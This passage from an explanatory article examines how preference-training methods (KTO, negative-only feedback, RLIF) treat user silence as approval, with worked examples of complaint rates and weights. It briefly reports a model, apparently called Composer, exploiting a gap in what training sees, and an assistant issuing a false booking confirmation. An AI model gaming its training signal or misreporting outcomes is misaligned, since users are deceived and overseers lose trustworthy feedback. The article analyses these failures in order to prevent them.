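where σ is the S-shaped curve from logistic regression and λ_D and λ_U are weights. Training raises the total value, which makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

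Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing the weights so that the total weight of the desirable examples is 1 to 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. If an operator labels the 300 complaints undesirable and the 9,700 silences desirable, each complaint should weigh 22 to 32 times as much as a silence.

These weights contain an assumption about dissatisfaction. Suppose a response appears many times in the log and a share q of its users complain. The S-shaped curve is equally steep for both labels, so KTO lowers the response's probability if

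λ_U × q > λ_D × (1 − q).

If the two labels have equal total weight, this is true when q is above 3%, the average complaint rate in the log. The threshold rises to 4.4% at the other end of the recommended range. KTO therefore treats a response as bad only if it gets clearly more complaints than average.

The threshold is reasonable under SCAR, where an above-average complaint rate means above-average dissatisfaction. It fails in the two-topic log because even a factual answer that disappointed every user would draw complaints only 2.5% of the time, so training would make that answer more likely. Choosing the weights separately for each topic would lower the threshold for factual answers to 1%, which corresponds to the topic's average dissatisfaction rate of 40%.

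An operator can avoid relying on silence by labeling only praised or independently checked responses as desirable. KTO works well even when one label is much more common than the other. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples, gave the rest more weight, and still got better results than with DPO, a widely used method that trains on pairs. But they discarded examples at random, and users who praise a chatbot aren't a random sample of satisfied users. Leaving out responses that draw no reaction also creates the gap that Composer exploited, because those responses have no effect on training.

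KTO gives little weight to examples whose labels strongly conflict with r, which Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest may protect it from wrong labels. This would help with a few stray errors but is unlikely to help with dissatisfied users who stay silent, because their conversations may look like any others. And since r is zero for every response at the start, KTO can't give doubtful labels less weight until training has changed the model.

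#### Learning from complaints alone

A model can also be trained on rejected responses alone. In *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind derive a method that lowers the probability of the rejected responses while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The penalty is essential because a list of 300 responses to avoid gives no indication of what to produce instead.

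The method maximizes

−(average log-probability of rejected responses) − β × KL.

The KL here is measured from the starting model to the new one. Apart from a constant, −KL is the average log-probability that the new model gives to responses from the starting model. If the starting model produced the log, the operator can estimate this average from all 10,000 conversations. Dividing the objective by β then gives

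average log-probability over everyone − (1/β) × average log-probability over complaints.

This has the same structure as the PU estimate that subtracts complaints from the whole log, with 1/β in place of α. Under SCAR, setting β to about 3.3 makes 1/β equal to the dissatisfaction rate of 0.3. The dissatisfied users' contributions then cancel on average, so the model learns to imitate only the responses that satisfied people.

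Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive a β equal to one divided by the share of rejected responses. An operator who used the 3% complaint rate as this share would set β to about 33. The subtraction would then remove only the 300 complaints, and the model would learn to imitate all 9,700 silent conversations. So a method that uses only negative feedback can still treat silence as approval, depending on how β is set.

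In practice, Abdolmaleki and colleagues tune a single β. They report that training on negative feedback alone is stable, but only with the penalty. An operator with few complaints should still watch for the overfitting described earlier for PU learning.

#### When silence can count as success

Rewarding silence has worked in one robotics study. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained robots while a person or a simulated expert watched and took over when the robot did something wrong. The action just before a takeover got a reward of −1, and every other action got 0. This reward uses only complaints, but the supervisor is paying attention and can see what the robot does.

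The simulated expert took over with a probability of about 95% when the robot's action was clearly worse than its own, and about 5% otherwise. If p is the chance that an action is bad, the expected reward is

−[0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)] = −(0.05 + 0.9p).

The reward falls steadily as p rises, so it ranks actions correctly despite the false alarms. If 2.5% of dissatisfied factual users complain and the operator's rule also wrongly flags 1% of satisfied ones, the factor 0.9 becomes 0.015 and the signal is 60 times weaker.

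To test how much the timing of the takeovers mattered, Luo and colleagues also ran the method with takeovers at random moments. These are average scores over experts of three skill levels, where 100 is the score of a good reference expert:

| Simulated task | Takeovers after poor actions | Takeovers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | 77.8 | 35.1 |
| Walking | 103.8 | 67.1 |
| Hopping | 108.5 | 90.9 |

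Timing mattered a lot for the pen task and less for hopping. The robots probably also learned from the expert's actions during takeovers, so the scores don't come from the reward alone. With a human supervisor, a real robot arm learned to insert a peg with a 100% success rate in six rounds of training and to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate in seven.

The robot's performance also dropped when Luo and colleagues made the simulated expert worse at recognizing poor actions. An operator could approximate supervision by a capable expert by paying qualified reviewers to watch a random sample of sessions and object to every failure they see. The reviewers would need to see the tool calls and error messages as well as the assistant's replies, because a reviewer who saw only the replies in the booking experiment would have had no reason to object to a false confirmation.
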